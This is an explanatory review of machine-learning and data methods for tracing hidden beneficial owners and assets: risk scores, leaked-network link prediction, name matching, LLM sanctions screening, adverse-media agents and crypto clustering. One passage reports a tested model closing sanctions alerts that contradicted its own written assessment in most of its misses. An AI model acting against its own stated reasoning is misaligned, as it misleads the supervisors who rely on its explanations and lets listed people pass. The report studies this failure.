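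Jofre and colleagues calculated the scores for 3.06 million companies in nine European countries. They then trained several models to identify companies that were listed, or whose owners were listed, in a commercial database of sanctions and enforcement actions. The models also used each company's country and industry. A logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted factors, did about as well as more elaborate methods. It correctly identified 83 percent of the sanctioned companies and wrongly flagged 13 percent of the others. For companies that had faced enforcement action, such as a seizure or a court case, it correctly identified 68 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent of the others.

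The test sets contained equal numbers of listed and unlisted companies, so the 87 percent precision for sanctioned companies is far higher than it would be in use. Only 117 of the 3.06 million companies were under sanctions. At the same error rates, screening all of them would flag about 97 sanctioned companies and 392,000 others.

Even the evidence for the balanced result is weak. To have enough examples, the researchers sampled repeatedly from the 117 companies until they had 1,170 records. They appear to have done this before setting aside a fifth of the data for testing, so copies of the same company could be in both the training and test data. The result may also depend heavily on country, because nearly a third of the sanctioned companies were Dutch, compared with 9 percent of all companies in the data.

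The enforcement labels also raise doubts. In the UK, 51 percent of companies had at least one owner with an enforcement entry, compared with 0.3 to 3.2 percent in the other eight countries. The researchers suggest that British companies may really have more owners involved in crime, or that the database may cover Britain better. Their model's AUC for British owners was 0.55, barely better than chance. The published version, Jofre, Bosisio and Riccardi's *Financial crime risk assessment* (2024), covers 2.6 million companies in eight countries and again reports strong predictive power.

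DATACROS has since added other warning signs to these three scores. Slides on the website of CEPOL, the EU's police training agency, list several, including links to PEPs, frequent changes of name or address, and anomalies in an owner's age or gender. These signs can help an analyst decide which company file to open first, but they do not identify the hidden owner.

### Looking for the owner in the accounts

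Italy's financial intelligence unit, part of the Bank of Italy, tried a different kind of evidence, company accounts. A mafia group can put a respectable name on the share register, but it still has to run the business, and its money may affect the accounts. Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2023), in *A machine learning approach for the detection of firms*, trained a boosted-tree model on measures such as cash, debt, profit and revenue per employee, along with each firm's province and industry. Their examples were 1,786 firms that the authorities had seized from organised crime or whose owners or managers had been investigated for links to it.

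Infiltrated firms made up 40 percent of the test set. The model identified 81 percent of them (its recall), and 84 percent of the firms it flagged were infiltrated (its precision). It wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other firms. These figures may overstate the model's accuracy because the researchers divided the data by yearly record and not by firm. An infiltrated firm had three or four records on average, so the model could have been trained on a firm's 2015 accounts and tested on its 2016 accounts. In a stricter trial, the researchers trained the model on four years of data and tested it on the next year, and both precision and recall fell to 79 percent. The same firm could still appear in both periods.

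Cariello and colleagues then scored 472,539 Italian companies and labelled 49,179 of them (10.4 percent) as risky. Even if none of the companies were infiltrated, a model that wrongly flags one honest firm in ten would flag about 47,000 of them, so the total is weak evidence of how many criminal firms Italy has. Southern Italy and the islands accounted for 70 percent of the flagged firms but only 29 percent of those scored. Mafia groups are stronger there, but the gap may also reflect policing, because police have looked harder in those regions and the model was trained on what they found.

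The researchers say the score cannot support an accusation without further proof. They propose using it to rank suspicious activity reports and to show supervisors which banks lend heavily to risky firms. In the title of the final version, Cariello, De Simoni and Iezzi (2024) describe firms as "linked to" organised crime instead of "infiltrated by" it. Its Italian abstract, *Un modello di machine learning per l'identificazione di aziende*, gives a sample size of more than 28,000 firms, so the 2023 figures describe an earlier model.

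The approach suits a construction firm in Calabria better than a shell company that owns one villa, because a shell has no staff, often has no revenue, and in many offshore centres publishes no accounts.

### What a leaked network cannot reveal

Leaks such as the Panama Papers seem to offer a way to identify a company's real owners. They contain the working files of firms that create offshore companies, and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) has combined five such leaks into one public network. It links 814,344 companies and trusts to 771,315 officers (the directors, shareholders and owners), and to addresses and intermediaries. A graph neural network might learn to find hidden owners if they leave traces among these links.

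Bingham (2027), in *When Concealed Links Cannot Be Recovered*, tested whether a program could tell a company's real owner from a decoy. The leaks reveal 84,172 ownership links, less than 5 percent of all the links between officers and companies. Bingham removed all of these ownership links from the network and had the program try to identify the real owners from the links that remained.

For some owners, the answer is provably no. Take a company, E, with two directors and an address. P owns E, and Q owns some other company. Once the ownership links are gone, neither P nor Q has any link at all. The proof then takes four steps:

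1. A program that uses only the structure of the network must give the same score to the same structure, whatever names the points carry.
2. Swap P and Q. Neither has any links, so no line in the network moves, and E keeps its directors and address.
3. The network after the swap is identical to the one before, so the program must score P as E's owner exactly as highly as it scores Q.
4. With the scores tied, the program can only guess. It picks P over Q half the time, which is an AUC of exactly 0.5.

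If a thousand officers have no links, the chance of ranking P first among them is at most one in a thousand. More data of the same kind, a larger network or a cleverer design cannot help, because nothing in the data distinguishes P from the others. The same reasoning applies to any officers who are interchangeable in relation to E, such as two people whose only link is to the same unrelated address.

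Bingham checked the proof with a simple score that counts the contacts an owner and a company share, either directly or one step removed. Each decoy was another owner with a similar number of links.

| Owner's remaining links | Ownership links tested | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,303 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 32,614 | 0.559 |
| 2–3 | 29,542 | 0.665 |
| 4–7 | 3,417 | 0.748 |
| 8–15 | 881 | 0.781 |
| 16–40 | 239 | 0.764 |
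| 41 or more | 176 | 0.955 |

The score works well only for a few exceptionally well-connected owners. About 94 percent of the tests concern owners with three links or fewer, and the average over the whole table is about 0.60. Even at 0.955, about 45 of 1,000 similar candidates would rank above the true owner. An investigator could work through a list of that length, but could not accuse someone just for ranking first.

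The score of 0.500 for isolated owners is the only proven limit. For owners with links, better models can beat the simple score. Bingham's graph neural network scored 0.670 for owners with one link, compared with 0.559 for the simple score, and up to 0.87 for other owners. The number of links is also a rough guide, because links help only if they lead towards the company. In the Pandora Papers, which supplied 44 percent of the ownership links, owners were linked to addresses and agents that served other companies, and the simple score stayed at 0.500 even for the owners with the most links.

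The paper overstates how many owners are isolated. A banner above its main figure puts the share at four in five, and the conclusion says isolated owners dominate the data, but the paper's own count is 20.6 percent. The banner may instead refer to the 76.2 percent of cases in which no chain of visible links joins the owner to the company. Most of the owners in those cases have links elsewhere in the network, and the proof that prediction is exactly a coin toss does not cover all of them.

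### How a test can flatter a model

Bingham also describes five mistakes that make a model appear able to identify owners when it cannot. Two involve decoys that reveal the answer. If every decoy shares the company's registered address, the model learns to pick the candidate who does not, and the AUC rises from 0.577 to 0.985. If every decoy has a visible link to the company, the model picks the candidate without one, and the AUC is 0.989. In real use, the owner would not be the only candidate without such a connection.

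Another mistake is to keep the owner fixed and compare the true company with a different one. The model then learns which kinds of company tend to have hidden owners, and it scores 0.765 even for isolated owners, whom it cannot identify. Drawing decoys from all officers causes a similar error. Most officers are not beneficial owners, so the model learns what owners look like in general, and its AUC for owners with one link rises from 0.670 to 0.876. The remaining mistake is to treat two people with the same common name as one person, which creates false links. These links accounted for about a quarter of the apparent successes from name matching.

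For each company, a fair test compares the true owner with decoys who own other companies and have a similar place in the network. Buyers of software that is supposed to reveal hidden owners should therefore ask where the decoys in its tests came from.

Facts from outside the network can distinguish P from Q. If a court record names P as E's owner, the proof no longer applies. Bingham found that readily available sources rarely help. Among isolated owners, 94.6 percent had a name that appeared nowhere else in the leaks. Matching names to better-connected entries recovered about 7 percent of cases, including some false matches, and trustworthy matches between leaks helped with at most 0.7 percent of cases. Only 0.04 percent of owners' names matched the US sanctions list.

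These figures show that name matching adds little, but they do not show whether other outside evidence would help. Most owners of offshore companies are not under sanctions, so a sanctions list was unlikely to match many of them. Bingham did not try land registers, court files, company accounts or the unprocessed documents in the leaks, which still contain much ownership information. A reporter who opens those documents may easily find an owner who is isolated in ICIJ's network.

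### From owners to their wealth managers

The people who hide owners are much easier to see than the owners themselves. In the ICIJ data, the top 1 percent of intermediaries account for 62.7 percent of the links between intermediaries and the companies they set up, and a single mass-registration address can connect about 37,000 entries. Bingham recommends directing analysis at these intermediaries and addresses.

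Chang, Harrington and colleagues (2023), in *Complex Systems of Secrecy*, go further and argue that governments should sanction wealth managers as well as their clients, or instead of them. They used the same leaks to build networks of clients and intermediaries for Russia, China, Hong Kong and the United States. The Russian network had 6,311 clients and 510 intermediaries. The researchers then deleted the three busiest intermediaries in each network, one at a time, and measured how well the rest stayed connected. The Russian and Chinese networks collapsed after one or two deletions, while the American and Hong Kong networks changed little.

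Much of that collapse follows from how the experiment works. The average client in the data had 1.036 intermediaries, so nearly every client had only one, and deleting an intermediary deletes most of its clients too. One of the measures exaggerates the effect further because it counts pairs of clients connected by a path. If half the clients in a connected group disappear, the number of pairs falls by about three quarters.

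A real client whose adviser comes under sanctions still owns the companies and can look for another adviser. Chang and colleagues reply that wealth managers are hard to replace, since their work takes rare skills and Russian clients trust very few people. This is plausible, and Harrington's earlier interviews with wealth managers support it, but the experiment does not test it because no client in the model looks for a replacement.

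The leaks may also make clients look more dependent than they are. Each leak comes from a limited set of firms, so a Russian with one adviser in the data may have others whose files never leaked. The 6,311 Russian clients are also not all oligarchs. The researchers found 26 sanctioned oligarchs in the leaks. The firm that served the most of them had six among its 369 clients, while a Bermuda firm with 72,316 clients served two. Sanctions on the firms with the most clients could therefore miss the advisers who matter most to the people governments want to reach.

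The study does make a good case for investigating intermediaries, since one firm's files can expose many clients. Judging whether sanctions on intermediaries work requires evidence about what their clients do next. In 2022 the United States, the EU and Britain restricted the sale of some accounting and company-formation services to Russians, and researchers could compare clients who lost an adviser with similar clients who did not. Chang and colleagues expected such data to appear.

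In the Netherlands, anyone who acts as a company director on a client's behalf needs a licence. In *Uncovering the Size of the Illegal Corporate Service Provider Industry*, Garcia-Bernardo, Witteman and Vlaanderen (2021) looked for intermediaries doing this work without one. They described 36,543 directors with 48 features, such as how many of a director's companies share an address or have foreign owners, and picked out those who most resembled 909 licensed providers.

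The method produced 2,944 unlicensed candidates. The researchers checked a random 100 by hand and judged 11 of them very likely to be illegal providers. This precision of 11 percent is lower than the Italian and DATACROS figures, but it was measured on the real population of directors rather than a balanced sample. Finding as many by random checks would have taken about eleven times the work. The researchers found one more among a further 100 directors whom only a second model had flagged, which suggests that the main method had missed few. They estimated that about 400 unlicensed providers were operating (margin of error 212 to 668), although no court had ruled on any of the cases they counted.

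Shared front people can also link companies whose real owner is unknown. In *Organized crime behavior of shell-company networks in procurement*, Nicolás-Carlock and Luna-Pla (2023) studied 228 Mexican shell companies that had taken about $49 million in contracts from public bodies in two states. They linked any two companies that shared an owner, manager or legal representative, and found clusters. The tax authorities had already listed all of these companies as shells, so the study shows how to map a scheme after its discovery. Such a map can still help an investigator tracing stolen public money decide which other contracts to examine.

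### What registers add, and who can see them

A beneficial ownership register can supply the link between owner and company, which no analysis of a leak can recover, but the link is accurate only if the filing is. The British register reports holdings in broad bands, such as 25 to 50 percent. Polovnikov and colleagues took the midpoint of each band and added up the owners' shares. Honest filings could not total more than 150 percent by this method, but 25,160 companies exceeded that, and one reached 2,562.5 percent. A program can catch impossible totals like these, but it can't use the same check to catch a nominee who falsely claims to own 100 percent of a company.

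Britain lets anyone download its register, so researchers could analyse all of it. The EU also used to require its members to open their registers to the public. On 22 November 2022 the EU Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case from Luxembourg, holding that it interfered too much with owners' privacy and the protection of their personal data. Luxembourg, the Netherlands and other countries soon closed public access.

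The Court accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the information. A 2024 directive turned this into a right of access for them, academics and some others, and gave member states until July 2026 to implement it. The right's usefulness for machine learning depends on whether it allows bulk access. A journalist can check a lead by looking up one company at a time, but α-ICON and the DATACROS scores need the records of every company in a chain and of many others for comparison.

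The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies in the United States to report their owners to FinCEN. The register was meant for law enforcement and, with the customer's consent, banks, but not for the public. In March 2025 FinCEN issued an interim rule that exempted every company formed in the United States, so only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report. Under that rule, a Delaware company that holds a mansion for a foreign official does not have to identify the official to FinCEN.

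## How are names and records matched to the right person?

Even a complete and accurate ownership register gives investigators only a name, which they must still match to a person. Banks checking customers against lists of politicians, prosecutors searching land registers and reporters reading leaks all rely on entity resolution to do this. A missed match leaves a minister's villa out of the trace, and a false match adds a villa that belongs to someone else, much as common names created false links in Bingham's leaked ownership data.

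### Why names are hard to compare

One person can appear in records under several names. In *More than a Technical Problem* (2025), OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and registers of politicians into one database, gives the example of a man who appears as "Mohammed Al-Fulan", "Mo Alfolan" and "Mike Fuller". Arabic and Hebrew writing omits many vowels, so a clerk who converts a name into Latin letters has to supply them, and two clerks may choose differently. The reference entry for Abd al-Karim in OpenSanctions' *Rosetta, not Roulette* (2025) has 23 spellings in eight scripts.

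Many people share a name. A birth date or identity number usually distinguishes them, but a bank screening a payment may have only a name and perhaps a country. Relatives, such as the two Obiangs of Equatorial Guinea, are even harder to tell apart because they often share a surname, an address and a family company.

### From candidates to a match

Comparing a bank's million customers with a list of 10,000 names would mean checking 10 billion pairs. Matching programs therefore start with a step called blocking, which keeps only pairs that have something in common, such as a passport number or several short runs of letters in the name. Blocking discards any true match that has none of these in common, and later steps cannot recover it.

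The program then compares the remaining pairs field by field. Fuzzy matching, which tolerates small differences in spelling, often counts how many letters must change to turn one name into the other. Turning "Sparkles Business Corporation" into "Sporks Business Corporation" takes three edits, so the two are 89 percent alike. OpenSanctions now uses a matcher that treats "Business Corporation" as generic and gives more weight to "Sparkles" and "Sporks", which are only 50 percent alike. The program then combines the comparisons into a score and uses a threshold to decide which pairs count as matches.

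### How much a matching field is worth

Many scoring systems follow a model that the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969. Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to free record-matching software, explains the calculation. When a field agrees, its weight is:

weight = log₂(*m* / *u*)

Here *m* is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person. It is below 1 because people change their names and clerks make mistakes. The chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people is *u*. Each additional point of weight doubles the odds of a match. If the field disagrees, the weight is log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The program adds the weights to a starting weight that reflects how rare matches are.

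Suppose a suspect owns one property in a land register with a million entries, and investigators know the suspect's surname and birth date. Before investigators compare any fields, each entry has a one-in-a-million chance of being the suspect's, which gives a starting weight of −19.93. Assume that surnames agree in 95 percent of true matches and birth dates in 98 percent, and that two strangers share a birth date once in 10,000 comparisons.

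The value of *u* for a surname depends on how common the surname is. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Frequently Occurring Surnames from the 2010 Census* lists 2,442,977 Smiths, about 0.8 percent of the population. The rarest surnames in its tables have 100 bearers each, or about one person in three million.

| | Smith | Surname with 100 bearers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | −19.93 | −19.93 |
| Surname agrees | +6.89 | +21.44 |
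| Birth date agrees | +13.26 | +13.26 |
| Total | 0.22 | 14.77 |
| Probability of a match | 54% | 99.996% |
| Probability from the surname alone | 0.01% | 74% |

A count confirms the result for Smith. The register would contain about 8,000 Smiths, and on average 0.8 of them would share the suspect's birth date by chance. An entry that matches on both surname and birth date is therefore almost as likely to belong to a stranger as to the suspect.

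This calculation assumes that the suspect is in the register. If there is only a 1 percent chance of that, the starting weight falls by 6.64 points. The probability for Smith then drops from 54 percent to about 1 percent, while the probability for the rare surname is still 99.6 percent. If investigators search many registers for a common name with little reason to expect the suspect in any of them, most of the matches will be other people.

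A matching first name that belongs to 1 person in 100 adds 6.57 points and, in the original example, raises the probability for Smith to 99 percent. But adding weights assumes that the fields agree independently, and particular first names and surnames often occur together. Splink's *Term-Frequency Adjustments* notes that "Mohammed Khan" is a fairly common full name although neither part is especially common, so separate weights for the two parts overstate the evidence.

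Family members violate the assumption more seriously. A minister's daughter with the same rare surname gets the same 21 points as the minister. Her different birth date subtracts only 5.64 points, and a shared home address could easily outweigh that.

People in some ethnic groups are more likely to share a surname. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *List of Top 15 Last Names in the United States* (2026), 14.2 percent of Hispanic people have one of their group's ten most common surnames, compared with 4.4 percent of white people. A program that gives every surname the same weight will tend to make more chance matches among Hispanic customers than among white customers.

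Fellegi and Sunter's method links pairs of records that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest for a person to decide. They proved that, for given error rates, no other rule leaves fewer pairs undecided. Winkler (2000), in *Frequency-Based Matching in Fellegi-Sunter Model of Record Linkage*, tested separate weights for common and rare names. In two files of 20,000 Los Angeles records, these weights raised the number of links from 12,455 to 13,136, mainly through rare names, although nobody had checked which links were true. Rare names could not make up for poor data in St Louis, where one file lacked many telephone numbers and had unreliable ages and addresses. The program linked only slightly more than 300 of 2,777 records there.

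### Language models on sanctions records

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, March 2026) is the first large public test of matching on sanctions data. It contains 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, covering people, companies, ships and political positions. OpenSanctions analysts judged whether the two records in each pair describe the same person or thing. About 94 percent of the records have names in Latin script and 5 percent in Cyrillic, with small numbers in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and other scripts. In nearly 4 percent of pairs, one name is in Latin script and the other is not.

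The researchers compared OpenSanctions' older matcher, which combines 18 measures of similarity, with nine language models. This table shows some of the results, using prompts without examples or automatically tuned wording. The last column is calculated from the researchers' counts of right and wrong answers.

| Method | F1 (%) | True matches missed (%) | Non-matching pairs accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
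| Older OpenSanctions matcher | 91.3 | 0.6 | 62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 1.3 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 97.8 | 0.7 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5 | 8.0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.5 | 1.3 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | 99.0 | 0.9 | 4 |

The F1 scores make the methods look closer than they are. Because 77 percent of the pairs are matches, a program that always answers "match" scores 87. A third of the pairs are matches that the database made automatically. For instance, when analysts merge two records of a politician, the database merges the linked records of the offices that politician held. These pairs raise every method's F1 score but do not affect the last column, where the difference is largest. OpenSanctions had set its matcher's threshold low because it preferred extra work for analysts to missed matches.

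In one mistake, the matcher gave a match score of 0.98 out of 1 to two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have different fathers and identity numbers, and one lives in Lahore and the other in Attock. The language models instead missed matches between names in different scripts, and they treated trivial errors, such as a birth date off by one day, as proof that two records belonged to different people.

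The best language models are far better than the older matcher, but a bank would see a smaller share of true matches than this test contains. If 10 of 10,000 candidate pairs were true matches, then at the error rates in the table, GPT-4o would accept about 390 wrong pairs and the older matcher more than 6,000. The prompt also instructed the models to answer "match" unless they found a conflict, and not to count missing data against a match. These instructions suit a collection made up mostly of matches, but a model that followed them with only a name to go on would merge different people who share that name.

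Speed is another obstacle. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), a US Federal Reserve study, tested four families of language models on 2,756 pairs of organisation names or addresses. The larger models raised 92 percent fewer false alerts than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11 percent more matches, but they were more than 10,000 times slower, at nearly half a second per pair. Using fuzzy matching for the clear cases and a language model for the rest cut the running time by 45 percent without losing accuracy. The study left out personal names because so many on the US sanctions list are transliterations, so its results apply more to shell companies than to their owners.

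### Can a language model clear the alerts?

When screening software raises a sanctions alert, a junior analyst compares the customer's name and birth date with the list entry. The analyst closes the alert if the customer is clearly someone else and otherwise passes it to an investigator. *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested whether language models could do the analyst's job. The test used open-weight models, which a bank can run itself, because Huyut works for a Turkish bank and Turkish law requires banks to keep their main computer systems in the country.

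Huyut recorded six hypotheses in November 2026 before running the models on the study data:

- The models would miss at most 2 percentage points more listed people than a fixed rule that applied the bank's policy on birth dates.
- They would pass fewer innocent customers to investigators.
- Fuzzy matching would find fewer Turkish spellings than exact names, and embeddings, which represent names as lists of numbers so that similar names lie close together, would recover some of the difference.
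- With embeddings added, the models would pass on more listed people than the rule.
- The models would miss more listed people when a birth date contained a small error.
- They would assess birth dates correctly in more than 95 percent of alerts.

The test used 7,103 entries from the British and EU sanctions lists and 12,200 invented customers. Of the customers, 1,200 represented listed people. Some had their exact names or known aliases, while others had reordered names, typing errors, or Turkish versions of Arabic or Cyrillic names, such as Abdurrahman for Abd al-Rahman. Half also had a small birth-date error, such as a swapped day and month, which was to be ignored under the bank's policy. The other 11,000 customers included namesakes with different birth dates, and people who shared a listed person's birth date but had only a similar-looking surname.

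All three models passed the safety test as registered. But the fixed rule had missed some listed people, which should have been impossible because it closed alerts only when birth dates conflicted, and no listed person was supposed to have a conflicting date. Huyut traced the problem to the program that created the small errors. For 21 customers, it had changed a date near the end of a month to the 18th, which the policy counted as a real conflict. The rule was therefore correct under the policy to close their alerts, and the test had given the models credit for leaving such alerts open.

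Without those customers, the rule missed nobody and no model passed the safety test. The hypothesis about passing on more listed people also failed. The hypothesis about small date errors held only for DeepSeek's model, and the other three held for all models.

| Method | Listed people missed (of 1,097 with alerts) | Innocent customers passed on (of 1,653 with alerts) | Main cause of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
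| Fixed rule | 0 | 298 | – |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 21 | 206 | Read small date errors as conflicts |
| qwen3.8-flash-next | 24 | 86 | Closed alerts against its own assessment |
| gemma-4-31b | 17 | 7 | Read variants as different names |

The Qwen model's mistakes would be especially hard for a supervisor to notice. In 17 of its 24 misses, it correctly explained why the customer could be the listed person but still closed the alert.

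The initial search missed more listed people than the models did when reviewing the resulting alerts. Fuzzy matching found only 69 percent of the Turkish spellings of Arabic names, and adding embeddings raised this to 74 percent. Across all name types, fuzzy matching alone missed 83 of the 1,200 listed people, several times as many as any model did. The exact ratio depends on how many difficult names Huyut included, but a bank with many customers who have such names should probably improve its search before automating the analysts' work.

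The models may save less work at a real bank, because most of the savings came from people who had a listed person's exact birth date and a similar surname, and few real customers are likely to have both. Huyut suggests having a rule compare the dates and a model compare only the names, while people check a sample of the alerts the model closes. Nobody has tested that combination yet.

### Scoring people by their press coverage

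Banks also search for adverse media, public reports that link a customer to crime or corruption. Keyword searches produce many false alerts, partly because a search for "arrested" matches "arrested development" as well as "arrested for fraud". In *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026) built an LLM agent that reads the articles and gives each person a score from 0 to 1.

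The agent searches the web for the person's name and downloads the top ten results. For each page, it picks out the most relevant passages and scores, from 0 to 1, how likely the page is to describe a person of that name, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. It then averages each score across the pages. A language model uses the scores and the reasons for them to assess how risky it would be to do business with the person.

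Chernakov and colleagues tested three language models on four groups of people. Average scores were between 0.015 and 0.029 for computer science researchers, who were chosen because they were unlikely to have committed financial crimes. They were 0.06 to 0.09 for PEPs, about 0.17 for people on financial regulators' watchlists, and 0.73 to 0.86 for people under US sanctions.

Researchers and sanctioned people have very different scores, but these groups are the easiest to tell apart. Searching for a prolific researcher mostly brings up research, whereas the results for a sanctioned person may well include the sanctions notice, so the score can partly duplicate the sanctions list. People fined or banned by a regulator scored much closer to the researchers than to sanctioned people. The study gives no error rates for any threshold, so a bank cannot tell how many customers it would wrongly flag.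 It also doesn't show whether corrupt politicians score higher than honest ones, which an asset tracer would want to know.

The identity question is also weak, because it only tests whether a page describes someone with the right name, and a page about a namesake would pass. The researchers acknowledge that the agent may confuse people with common names.

### When the press is hostile

The three questions don't cover who published an article or whether it is true. The prompts restrict the model to explicit statements, which discourages speculation but doesn't filter out false accusations that a newspaper states outright. Suppose seven of the ten results repeat a state news agency's claim and score 0.9 for negativity, while the other three are neutral profiles that score 0.1. The average is 0.66, even though the seven articles have a single source. The final model might detect the smear and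 give it less weight, but Chernakov and colleagues did not test this.

The agent reads only English and gives old articles the same weight as new ones. A dissident's rebuttal in Russian or Arabic would not count against an attack in English, and a later retraction would count no more than the original story. These errors favour people who control the press. A kleptocrat who controls the domestic press may also have little bad coverage to find, and flattering articles can push that coverage out of the top ten.

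Planted stories can also reach the databases that banks buy. Hazim Nada, whose company Lord Energy lost its banks' confidence, alleges that a firm called Alp ran a smear campaign for the United Arab Emirates. In his complaint, according to Swissinfo, Nada says the firm commissioned articles, edited Wikipedia and sent pseudonymous tips to World-Check, a database that Lord Energy's banks used. Nada's father had been prominent in the Muslim Brotherhood, but Nada denies ever being associated with it. Human editors do not always filter out weak material. The Intercept's *Flimsy Evidence and Fringe Sources Land People on Secretive Banking Watch List* (2017) describes World-Check entries for Human Rights Watch and Médecins Sans Frontières that contained no specific allegations.

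Better matching cannot help when an accusation is already matched to the right person. *The Kremlin Has Weaponized Western Financial Checks to Punish Russian Dissidents* (Prokopenko, 2025) describes the case of Dmitry Navosha, a Belarusian media founder. A Dow Jones compliance database correctly recorded that the Belarusian KGB had put him on a terrorist list, but gave no context. Britain's data protection regulator rejected his complaint, saying it had no power to challenge Belarusian court decisions.

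Prokopenko suggests looking for signs that a state is abusing its lists. Russia's terrorist list, for example, was growing by about 300 people a month in 2025, and one in ten people on it was a minor. A press-based score could give less weight to accusations from such a state, but it would also discount the state's accurate reports of theft by its own officials.

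## How are hidden assets located, and when is the result evidence?

After matching a name to the right person, an investigator still has to find what that person owns. The search usually moves from the suspect to relatives, advisers and companies, and then to houses, boats and accounts. Software can speed up most of this work. If it finds a title deed, a court can read the deed without needing to consider how it was found. But often no document confirms a program's inference that two bitcoin addresses have the same owner, so the court has to decide whether to trust that inference.

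### Reading leaked and seized documents

A leak or a seized server can hold millions of emails, scans and contracts. Programs turn the scans into searchable text and pick out names, dates and sums. The Pandora Papers, which ICIJ began publishing in 2021, contained 11.9 million files from 14 firms that served offshore clients. Only about 4 percent of the files were structured, such as spreadsheets. ICIJ used machine learning to find particular forms inside longer documents and separate them, so that other programs could extract the details. Reporters could catch mistakes by opening the original page.

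The Luanda Leaks, a 2020 investigation by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), examined the fortune of Isabel dos Santos, the daughter of Angola's former president. Keyword searches miss documents that use unexpected words, so the news site Quartz built a tool for ICIJ that compared documents by meaning. A reporter who had found one useful document could then look for others like it.

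The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) has worked on a similar tool for emails. Transparency International gives "Please delete your e-mail after reading" as an example of a sentence the tool should catch, although no single word in it is suspicious. People in honest offices also write such sentences, about salaries or a colleague's health, so a hit is useful for little more than deciding where to start reading.

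Large language models can also summarise a file or extract facts from it. U4's *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review from a Norwegian research centre, cites an OECD survey in which anti-corruption agencies and auditors saw particular promise in using these models to review documents. Because evidence is confidential, an agency may not be free to send it to an outside company. U4 notes that agencies can now run capable open-weight models on their own computers for narrow tasks such as sorting documents and extracting names.

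### Searching property registers

Many land registers let the public search by address but not by owner. To search by owner, an asset tracer needs a bulk copy of the register. The land registry for England and Wales publishes lists of properties owned by companies, including foreign ones, and a program can join these lists to company registers by name or registration number. The program might link a minister to a spouse, the spouse to a company they direct, and that company to a flat in London. Each step requires a correct match between records, which common names make harder.

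Ships and aircraft are easier to follow in one respect, because they carry permanent numbers. A large ship keeps its International Maritime Organization number when its name, flag and owner change, and an aircraft keeps its manufacturer's serial number when its registration changes. A program can use these numbers to link old and new register entries, and position signals may show where the ship or aircraft is now. The register may still not show who owns it. American rules largely reserve aircraft registration for citizens and permanent residents, so many foreign owners register through a trustee, who is then named in place of the owner.

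Traces become less reliable as they get longer. If a trace has five links, each 90 percent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, the whole trace has only a 59 percent chance of being right. Investigators can improve those odds by checking each link against the original record.

### Comparing declared income with property

Many countries require officials to declare their income and property every year. A program can then calculate how much of an official's wealth has no visible source:

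unexplained wealth = increase in assets + spending − lawful income

Suppose a customs officer starts the year with $40,000 in savings, earns $60,000, spends $20,000 on living costs, buys a flat for $150,000 and ends the year with $30,000 in savings. The officer's assets have grown by $140,000. Adding the living costs and subtracting the salary leaves $100,000 unexplained. An inheritance or a bribe could account for all of it.

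Ukraine's National Agency on Corruption Prevention automates this kind of check. Its software compares each electronic declaration with state registers, such as those for land, vehicles and companies. The software then uses fixed rules to turn the discrepancies into a risk score, which helps the agency choose which declarations its inspectors examine in full. Since 2024 the agency has also used software to complete some low-risk checks without an inspector.

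Armenia replaced its older digital system for processing officials' asset declarations in 2023 because it left most of them unprocessed. According to Transparency International, the new system uses machine learning. It compares each declaration with the official's earlier ones and with other state databases, and flags discrepancies that may point to a conflict of interest or corruption. The public can read the declarations but cannot see which ones were flagged. Keeping the flags secret protects officials whose discrepancies have an innocent explanation, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the commission that runs the system ignores flags on powerful people.

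An official can defeat these checks by putting a flat in a cousin's name, or by declaring a large sum of cash that does not exist and later claiming to have used it to buy property. National registers also omit property abroad, where kleptocrats often buy. In the worst cases, calculating the gap between income and spending is rarely the obstacle. Anyone could see that Teodorin Nguema Obiang's spending exceeded his salary, but his father's government had no wish to act.

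### What LLM agents add

An LLM agent can combine these searches. *Reflecting on INSOL London 2026* (Armstrong, 2026) reports the view of practitioners at an insolvency conference that AI platforms can do part of an analyst's work in minutes, gathering news in several languages, company filings and online traces into one case file. Other tools sort WhatsApp messages and emails by date so that investigators can concentrate on conversations about money. Armstrong expects the savings to make smaller cases worth pursuing.

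Armstrong works for Kroll, a consultancy that sells asset tracing, and gives no error rates or measured savings. Agencies do not appear to have published such figures for their own AI agents either. Armstrong's warnings are more useful than the promises because they run against Kroll's commercial interest. Fraudsters already use AI to forge documents and alter data, and an agent that directs investigators to one place can cause them to miss evidence elsewhere. Analysts still have to check the primary sources.

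That last step also turns an agent's work into evidence. A prosecutor can obtain a certified copy of the deed or a bank's records under a court order, and show the court those instead of the agent's summary. The agent's mistakes then waste time but do not enter the case. This works only if the agent records where it found each fact.

### Following cryptocurrency

Bitcoin's public ledger, the blockchain, records the time, amount and addresses of every payment, but no names. An address works roughly like an account number, and one user can have thousands. Tracing therefore starts with clustering, or grouping the addresses that seem to belong to the same owner.

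Suppose a user has 0.6 bitcoin at address A and 0.5 at address B, and wants to pay a seller 0.8. The user's wallet software draws on both addresses. Ignoring fees, it sends 0.8 to the seller's address, S, and returns 0.3 in change to a new address, C. Two rules of thumb, or heuristics, apply:

- Co-spending: spending from A and B requires the private key (a kind of password) for each, so one user probably controls both. If B later pays jointly with a fourth address, D, then A, B and D all join the same cluster.
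- Following change: one of the two receiving addresses probably belongs to the sender. An analyst might guess C because nobody has used it before.

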